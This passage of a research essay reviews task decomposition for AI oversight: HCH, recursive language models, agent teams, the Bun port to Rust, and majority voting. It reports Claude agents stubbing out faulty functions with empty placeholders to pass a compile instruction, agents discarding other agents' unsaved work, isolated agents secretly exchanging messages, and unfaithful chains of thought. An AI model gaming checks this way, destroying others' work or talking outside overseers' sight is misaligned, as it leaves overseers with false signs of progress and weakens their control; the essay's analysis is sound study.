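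People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers couldn't have raised the model's accuracy by more than 8.9 percentage points. Those questions were also hard to identify, because GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception tasks was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Jain and colleagues had benefited from a fact-checker that was usually less confident when it was wrong.

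On questions where the model had low confidence, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a change that could be due to chance.

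Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied this problem more closely with 416 raters and 3,957 items. The items included plans for AI agents that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. Three raters judged each item, with or without help, and their most common answer was used. One kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The list was in random order and left out Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from simply picking its top answer. The table compares the raters with Sonnet working alone. The figures for raters with help are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

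| Result | Raters without help | Raters with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People and model both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

The raters' overall accuracy was about the same without help (62.5%) as with it (61.7%). But the share of items that the raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or Sonnet could have reached 78.0% accuracy with the unaided raters, but only 72.4% with those who had help. A study that reported only the raters' accuracy would have missed most of this loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in other ways, so the help may not have caused the whole change.

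Raters often failed to pick a correct alternative even when it was on the screen. On conversations that tested for lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Seeing the candidate answers also made raters more lenient towards dangerous plans. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without the candidates, but only 81.2% with them. They became more accurate on safe plans, which fits a general shift towards approving plans.

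Unaided people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, so a person can be a more useful second opinion than another model. But it is hard to know when to prefer the person's answer. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between human and model answers based on confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

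Both studies also tested a method closer to factored cognition. In Xu and colleagues' version, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them all. People answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results. On low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for long texts, 18 for very hard expert questions and 10 for questions that required a web search, but lowered it by 41.7 points for graduate-level science questions. Each figure is rough because it comes from only about 15 questions.

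The method made no difference for deception, and in this case the researchers could see why. When a conversation was about gardening, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice. None of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so nobody answered the original question. A person at the top of an HCH tree could make the same mistake, but in this experiment the person didn't choose how to divide the question.

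Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question. With Gemini as the helper, raters' accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But when Gemini was wrong, raters were right only 21.8% of the time, down from 36.2%. This drop was almost as large as the one with the candidate answers. On a set of factual questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person, so the raters were again mostly reviewing a complete answer, in smaller pieces.

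## Language models that delegate to copies of themselves

By 2022 language models could split a question and answer the parts, so researchers could replace the people in the tree, who had been its slowest component, with models. A language-model program does this with ordinary code that calls a model many times, each time with a separate prompt. Ought built such programs for Elicit, its assistant for searching and reading academic papers. A developer chose how those programs split the question, but newer systems leave that choice to the model.

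### Finding the step that fails

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved its programs. A developer writes a simple program, runs it on papers with known answers and traces each wrong answer to the step that caused it. The developer then changes only that step, perhaps by splitting it further or giving the model more of the paper, and reruns the test. To make this practical, Ought built a viewer that shows every call to the model in a tree, with the exact prompt and reply.

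One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph. The answer was wrong for 14 of 48 trials. These errors came from the selection step, because all 14 trials had used a placebo but the program had picked a paragraph where this wasn't clear.

The developers then had the program approach the question in two ways. It listed the groups of participants and asked whether any had received a placebo, which is how the developers themselves read a trial. It also asked the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and the viewer showed that nearly all of the improvement came from asking about each paragraph rather than from imitating the way the developers read. A plain search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label"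 reached 94%, so this question barely needed a language model. Describing the placebo was harder. The word search managed it for only 10% of the trials, and the final program for 65%.

| Question | First program | Final program | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
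| Which groups took part in each experiment? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

On the fifth question, the developers separated errors in selecting paragraphs from errors in answering. When they selected the right paragraphs themselves, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so the remaining errors came from the answering step. In one case the model replied only that patients had complied well, but the correct answer also gave their average daily calorie intake. Showing the model examples of good answers helped. Other changes made the program worse. For example, an extra step to remove irrelevant paragraphs lowered accuracy on this question from 61% to 54%. The developers could notice this drop only because they had the correct answers.

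Good subanswers don't guarantee a good final answer either. Reppert and colleagues cite an earlier study of this "compositionality gap", which found that models still got about 40% of the full questions wrong when they could answer every subquestion correctly.

### Supervising the steps or the result

Ought's process-based systems rely on supervising each step (process supervision), not just the result (outcome supervision). Suppose a model forecasts how many people will use a new metro line in ten years. Nobody can tell whether the forecast is right until then, so outcome supervision would have to reward forecasts that seem right in the meantime. But a person can already check whether the model compared the line with similar ones and allowed for a shrinking population. Process supervision also gives a model fewer chances to exploit flaws in the final assessment, for example by misleading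 the rater.

Feedback on the steps takes more human work, however. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment with mathematical word problems in which such feedback improved the reasoning but required more labelling than feedback on the answers.

Their own project was also a limited test, because the developers supervised the writing of a program while the model inside it stayed mostly the same, and they always knew the correct answers. They expected models to take over splitting tasks and finding faulty steps, while people could still understand in principle how the system reached its answers. They warned that without better tools, outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision on performance. The reasoning models that appeared two years later did learn largely from rewards for correct results.

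### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Checking a step is useful only if the step influenced the answer. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may instead choose an answer for another reason, such as a hint from the user, and then write a plausible justification that doesn't mention the hint.

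Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting the question helps. One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three methods:

- In a chain of thought, the model reasons freely in a single text.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in a single text.
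- In factored decomposition, it writes the subquestions, and separate calls answer them. One call sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and another sees only the question about Paramore. A final call receives the original question with both dates, 1996 and 2004.

If the user adds that the answer is probably "no", the calls that look up the dates don't receive this remark, so they can't adjust the dates to fit it. Later subquestions also often contain earlier answers, which makes those answers harder to ignore. The remark still has some influence, because the calls that split the question and combine the results do receive it.

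The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. To test faithfulness, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Decomposition in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
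| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The last row is the best evidence for separate calls. Writing subquestions in a single text didn't protect the model from the suggestion, and may have made it more susceptible. The middle row is harder to interpret because a system whose answers depend on its written steps is easier to check but also easier to mislead, since the answers depend on any mistakes in those steps. In another test, where the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", the three methods did about equally well.

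Answering subquestions in separate calls also reduced accuracy compared with chain of thought. With examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% of questions right. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 percentage points, while separate calls raised it by only 2.1. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes generated the same unanswerable subquestion again. Ought's volunteers had also struggled to put all the necessary context into a subquestion.

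These results come from one obsolete model, so the size of the loss may be different today. However capable the model is, text that a call never receives can't influence its reply. Separating the calls fails to protect against a hint if whoever writes the subquestion includes it.

### Recursive language models

In Ought's programs, a developer decided in advance which calls to make. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model write the program while it works, so that it could process very long texts. GPT-5 could take in 272,000 tokens at once, but its answers got worse well before the text reached that length. Agents often deal with this problem by repeatedly summarising what they have read, but summarising loses details that seem unimportant at the time, as it did in the summaries of novels.

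A recursive language model works like this:

1. Software stores the user's whole text as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only basic information, such as the text's length and first few words, and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the text, read parts of it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a model on any piece. Each call has its own context, and the code stores the reply in another variable.
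4. The environment runs the code and shows the model the beginning of whatever it printed. The model then writes more code.
5. When the code stores something in a variable called Final, the software returns it as the answer.

Suppose a city has collected 5,000 comments on two transit designs and wants to know how many residents prefer the first because of its cost. The model could write code like this:

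```
count = 0
for comment in comments:
    reply = ask("Does this resident prefer the first design " +
                "because of its cost? Answer yes or no. " + comment)
    if reply == "yes":
        count = count + 1
Final = count
```

These few lines make 5,000 calls. In many earlier systems the model could also delegate, but it had to write out each request in words, so it could make only a few. The variable works much like a pointer in strong HCH, because the top-level model can pass on material it hasn't read. If the recursion limit is one level, the calls go to an ordinary language model. With a higher limit, each call can go to another recursive model that writes its own code and makes further calls.

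Zhang and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task. In the first, the model answered questions about collections of program code. In the second, it combined facts from a few documents in a set of 1,000 totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. In the third, it had to classify nearly every line of a text, and in the fourth, it had to find all pairs of entries that met some condition. The table shows the scores out of 100 and the average cost per task. GPT-5 wrote the top-level code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls.

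| Method | Program code | 1,000 documents | Classifying lines | Finding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Text in a variable, no calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Up to two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
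| Up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from putting the text in a variable, and delegation added little. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on them when it had the text in a file. Delegation made more difference when the answer depended on almost every line, because separate calls could read each line and judge its meaning, while the model without delegation had to rely on keywords. The improvement in finding pairs continued through all three levels, but that test has only 20 questions. The test of classifying lines has 50, so one question is worth two points.

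Costs varied widely. A typical run was cheaper than having GPT-5 read the text directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. The researchers also warn that the number of calls could grow out of control.

More levels don't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, going from one level to three raised the score on the 1,000 documents from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered the score for classifying lines from 48.0 to 32.0. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and each additional level introduced more code that could fail. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks, but a second level reduced it. In one example, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The argument for HCH relies on answers continuing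 to improve over many levels, but results so far are mixed even for the second and third levels.

Choosing how to split a problem is still difficult for models too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. It answered them directly, then as a recursive model, and finally as a recursive model with hints on how to split them.

| Percentage solved | GPT-5.2 directly | Recursive, choosing its own split | Recursive, with hints |
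|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it split the problem itself than when it didn't split it, but the hints more than made up for the loss. Similarly, in John Duncan's experiment with people, test problems became very easy once someone had divided them. Some of the gain in logic and chess probably comes from being able to run code rather than from delegation.

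Models can learn to delegate better. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of the much larger Qwen3-Coder working recursively, and the small model's scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%. Qwen3-8B learned to manage the calls, which it still needs for every new question, whereas distillation in IDA trains a new model to give the team's answer without a team.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter version that is closer to weak HCH. The model works on each subproblem in a new text, called a frame, and sees only that frame. When it has solved the subproblem, it passes only the answer back to the frame above.

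### Teams of agents

Companies also use delegation in products that search the web. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system where a lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context and reports what it found, and the lead agent decides whether to ask for more. One test was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The system succeeded by dividing the companies among subagents, while a single agent that searched for the members one after another failed.

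On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is encouraging for amplification, because the helpers were weaker than the model they helped. But the team also had more resources. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of another search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it. That would be consistent with IDA, whose amplification step is meant to turn extra computation into better answers. Testing the factored cognition hypothesis requires a comparison in which both sides have the same budget.

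*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes such a comparison across 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, keeping the tools, prompts and computation the same. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents with a central coordinator, agents dealing with each other directly, and a mixture of these arrangements. No arrangement was best for every task. Teams did better than a single agent when their way of coordinating suited the structure of the task, and worse when it didn't. More capable models did better on average under every arrangement.

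Anthropic's multi-agent system worked best on questions with many independent directions to explore. It worked less well on tasks where every agent needed the same context or the parts depended heavily on each other, and in 2025 Anthropic put most programming in this group.

Instructions also had to be much more precise than expected. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent a goal, a format for its reply, advice on sources and clear limits, which is similar to the detail crowd workers needed. It also set rules for how many agents to use for a question.

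Even with good instructions, larger teams spend more effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this for teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, since total tokens kept rising as agents were added, and tokens don't measure the quality of the application.

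### One engineer and 64 agents

A programming project in May 2026 used many more agents than this. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three experienced engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in how the project looks.

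Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Soylent had also separated writing from checking.

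Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with each other. They shared one working directory, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded all unsaved changes, including those of other agents. Separate copies of the code for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and split the agents between four copies. Later, some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that instructing the agents was no longer enough, so he had the operating system limit the tests' memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times.

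The first complete translation didn't work. After Sumner reorganised the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software sorted by file and distributed among the agents. Claude had been told to get every part to compile, and it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. This satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose, a common result of optimising for a proxy. Rather than repair the functions himself, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that the problem stopped within hours.

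The agents then worked through failing tests until Bun passed its whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had removed any. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that had always run in Zig didn't run in the finished Rust program, because Rust's compiler removes that kind of check from release versions.

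Sumner read much of the code himself and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He couldn't have read all of it in that time, because the port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 35 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found evidence for at least this part of his account when he looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and saw a Bun version number that hadn't been officially released.

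The project shows that one person can direct a very large amount of divided work under favourable conditions. The old program already divided the task into files and showed what each file should do, and the result could be checked with the compiler and tests instead of anyone's opinion. A team designing a new program would have to create the division and the tests itself, and no equivalent test suite exists for a transit plan.

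### How these systems differ from HCH

All of these systems split tasks among models, but none of them is HCH with the person replaced by a model.

| | Who does the work | What the workers share | What judges the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Copies of one person | Only questions and answers | The person who asked |
| Recursive language model | In the main tests, GPT-5 with calls to GPT-5-mini | Text that the caller's code passes on | The caller, or the code it wrote |
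| Anthropic's research system | Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents | Instructions and reports | The lead agent |
| Bun port | Copies of Claude with different roles | Guides, files and a machine | Other copies, the compiler and the tests |

**Shared memory.** In weak HCH, a bad answer reaches only the copy that asked for it, although that copy may pass it on. Agents that share files can all read the same guide, which saves each of them from working out the same rules. But one error in the guide can affect every agent's work, and one agent can destroy another's work. Designers also can't assume that copies they meant to isolate will stay isolated. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Such exchanges weaken any safety argument that relies on each copy seeing only its own piece.

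In HCH, a way of splitting a question is good if the person would endorse it. The models in these systems learn mainly from whether the final result is good. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained one small recursive model only with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Such training can make a model better at delegating, but it doesn't reward the model for splitting questions in ways people can follow.

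Judging a system by its results can also miss faults in its process. Anthropic mostly judges its research system this way, because two runs can reach the same good answer by different routes. A language model scored the reports partly on the quality of their sources, but it took human testers to notice that early versions preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Anthropic then updated the agents' instructions with advice on choosing sources.

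Reppert and colleagues wanted people to be able to inspect every step, and the newer systems still make this possible. A recursive model's code and calls are readable text, and Bun's history contains 6,502 changes. But people read only a small part of such records. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors how its agents make decisions and interact without looking at the content of individual conversations. Sumner concentrated on the process and the reviewing agents. In both cases, people supervise the whole system, while models or programs check most individual steps. Zhang and colleagues say safeguards for recursive models remain largely unexplored.

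## How errors accumulate and what voting repairs

In the Bun port, the compiler and the tests caught most mistakes before they could spread. Without such checks, a divided task becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows, even if every worker is good.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them have to be right, and each fails independently with probability e. The whole task then succeeds with probability

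(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is 1% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Accuracy fell with each level of the 2018 IDA experiment for the same reason. Ought concluded that a method which makes more calls to people must become more reliable as well as more capable.

The formula assumes that nobody repairs a mistake later, which is often close to true for current AI agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely notice or undo early mistakes, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks.

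One way to catch mistakes is to give each step to three workers and take the majority answer. If there are only two possible answers, the step fails when at least two workers are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

With e at 1%, this is 0.000298, so the task of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 74% of the time. With five workers per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

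The workers have to vote after every step, because if three workers each did all 1,000 steps alone and compared their final results, all three would almost certainly be wrong. Dividing a task creates more places where it can fail, but it also lets workers correct errors at each one.

The mathematician John von Neumann used this idea to prove that a computer can be reliable even if its parts are not. As Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis recount, his design computes each intermediate result several times and takes the majority. The parts that count the votes can fail too, so with three votes per majority, the method stops working once each part errs one time in six.

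The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 concerns groups choosing between two options by majority vote. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, when three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

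Christiano proposed reliability amplification as a remedy for small risks that add up over the rounds of IDA. It uses the same redundancy to keep AI systems aligned. In *Universality and security amplification* he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies might want this on only one day in a billion, because two copies are very unlikely to have the urge at once.

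### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading reasoning models had failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, the company behind the experiment.

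The system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for every move. The call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call includes the rest of the history.

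MAKER keeps collecting votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, rather than stopping at a fixed number. This stopping rule is sensible because, with independent voters and two options, confidence in the leading answer depends only on the margin, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a vote of 8 to 6 gives 84.5% confidence, the same as a vote of 2 to 0. The system can therefore settle easy moves quickly and collect more votes on close ones.

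Let p be the chance that one call is right. In the worst case all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, and the right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table uses this formula to show what a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right would require:

| Error rate of a single call | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
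| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 30-disk puzzle, which takes a thousand times as many moves, would need a lead of four instead of three.

Asking for more moves per call would be far more expensive. At an error rate of 1% per move, only about 0.004% of 1,000-move answers would be entirely right, and the system would need several identical correct answers. By the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost about 17,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

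They first tried several models on a sample of moves and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. One reasoning model made fewer errors and so needed fewer votes, but its higher price made it more expensive overall. With k set to 3, MAKER got every move right, using more than three million calls. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the experiment, puts the cost at about $3,500, or roughly a tenth of a cent per call.

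Before counting votes, MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model overlooked that a disk was underneath another, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

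Software can often repair a badly formatted answer, and the researchers did this in early tests. Discarding such answers worked better because it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. An earlier check ran 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times, but that sample was too small to reveal rare shared errors.

One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed the disks on the third peg from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. The right move was to take disk 2 off the top. Some calls read the list from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, but they wrote 13 in two different places in the list. Votes had to match in both the move and the new position, so the software counted these as two different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead. If most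 calls had made exactly the same mistake, more votes would have confirmed it.

### When voters make the same mistake

An average error rate doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose a model gets 1% of a task's 1,000 steps wrong. If every step has the same 1% risk, taking a majority vote of three answers at each step raises the chance of completing the task correctly to 74%. If the model always fails on the same ten steps and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but no number of votes will make the task succeed.

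Copies of one model are likely to have such blind spots because they have the same training and, in a vote, usually the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each call, which might help. In HCH, a message that corrupts one copy of a person would corrupt every copy who reads it. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make harmful inputs harder to find.

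Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from especially tempting wrong answers, but it makes voting less reliable whatever the cause.

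More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, had argued on theoretical grounds that voters' competence and independence are in tension. For example, learning from the same good evidence can make voters more accurate, but it also exposes them to the same misleading evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. If k voters have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

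k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main task, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only about 2.6.

| Task | Independent votes the panel is worth | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single model | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
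|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (main set) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, different sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits the events? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main task, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

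The first three tasks somewhat exaggerate the models' failures, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the last task had definite answers, and the panel of models was worth no more votes there. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes by a similar estimate, although scoring people against their own majority favours them.

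When voters' errors are correlated, voting needs more voters to reach the same accuracy, but its accuracy is limited only by how often something misleads most voters at once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such circumstances, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds at most about 37% of the time, however many voters there are.

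*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval may be a sign of a shared mistake if agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

### Steps that are matters of judgement

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The puzzle already consists of separate moves, the researchers supplied the strategy, and each move has one right answer that software can compare exactly. The researchers also knew all the right answers, so they could measure the error rate and choose k before the full run. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than whether they can devise one.

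In a smaller trial, the model also chose how to split each problem. It proposed several ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and further calls to the model voted for one. The system then solved the parts in the same way and voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has a single right answer, but this trial is closer to HCH because nobody supplied the split.

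Choosing the split first also keeps the tree much smaller. Suppose each person in an HCH tree asks five subquestions, and three people answer each subquestion and vote. If they split it differently, each needs their own branch, so the tree grows by a factor of 15 per level instead of five. The tenth level would then have about 59,000 times as many people. If they agree on a split first, they can share the answers to the same five subquestions.

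Many steps in comparing two transit systems have no single right answer. Five people estimating the cost of a tunnel will probably give five different figures. Taking the median reduces the effect of one wild guess, but if all five estimates are too optimistic, the median will be too. Written answers are harder to combine, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. A model can do this, but it can make mistakes, like the unreliable vote counters in von Neumann's computer.

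Christiano proposes that in such cases three copies discuss a decision, suggest one action each and vote on which suggestions are acceptable. If each copy goes wrong with a small probability ε, the chance that two do is about 3ε², but the chance that one does is about 3ε. Choosing at random among the three suggestions whenever one copy goes wrong would bring the failure rate back to ε, so the two good copies have to be better than chance at recognising the bad suggestion. If 99 good answers and one bad one all look equally plausible to them, no vote can reduce the risk below 1%.

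When decisions depend on each other, the copies also have to agree on a plan. Otherwise, choosing one copy's first step commits the group to an idea that only that copy understands, and the others can't take over if it fails.

Examining the reasons behind each answer may help when most voters share an error. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the agents' reasoning so that a well-supported answer can win even if few agents gave it. But this method also assumes that each question has one correct answer.

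Without known answers, nobody can measure how often voters are wrong or calculate how large a lead to require. This matters most when voters disagree as often as Ought's judges did. The jury theorem applies to a value judgement, such as how to weigh journey times against fares, only if there is a correct answer for the voters to find. A unanimous vote by copies of one model would show only that the model answers consistently.

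## How these schemes differ from purely human collective intelligence

Companies, markets and research communities have divided hard problems among people for centuries, with a strong financial incentive to do it well. Their record is evidence about how far people can divide thinking, but it applies to HCH and IDA only if copies of a person or a model face the same difficulties as employees, traders and volunteers.

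### What the record of human organisations suggests

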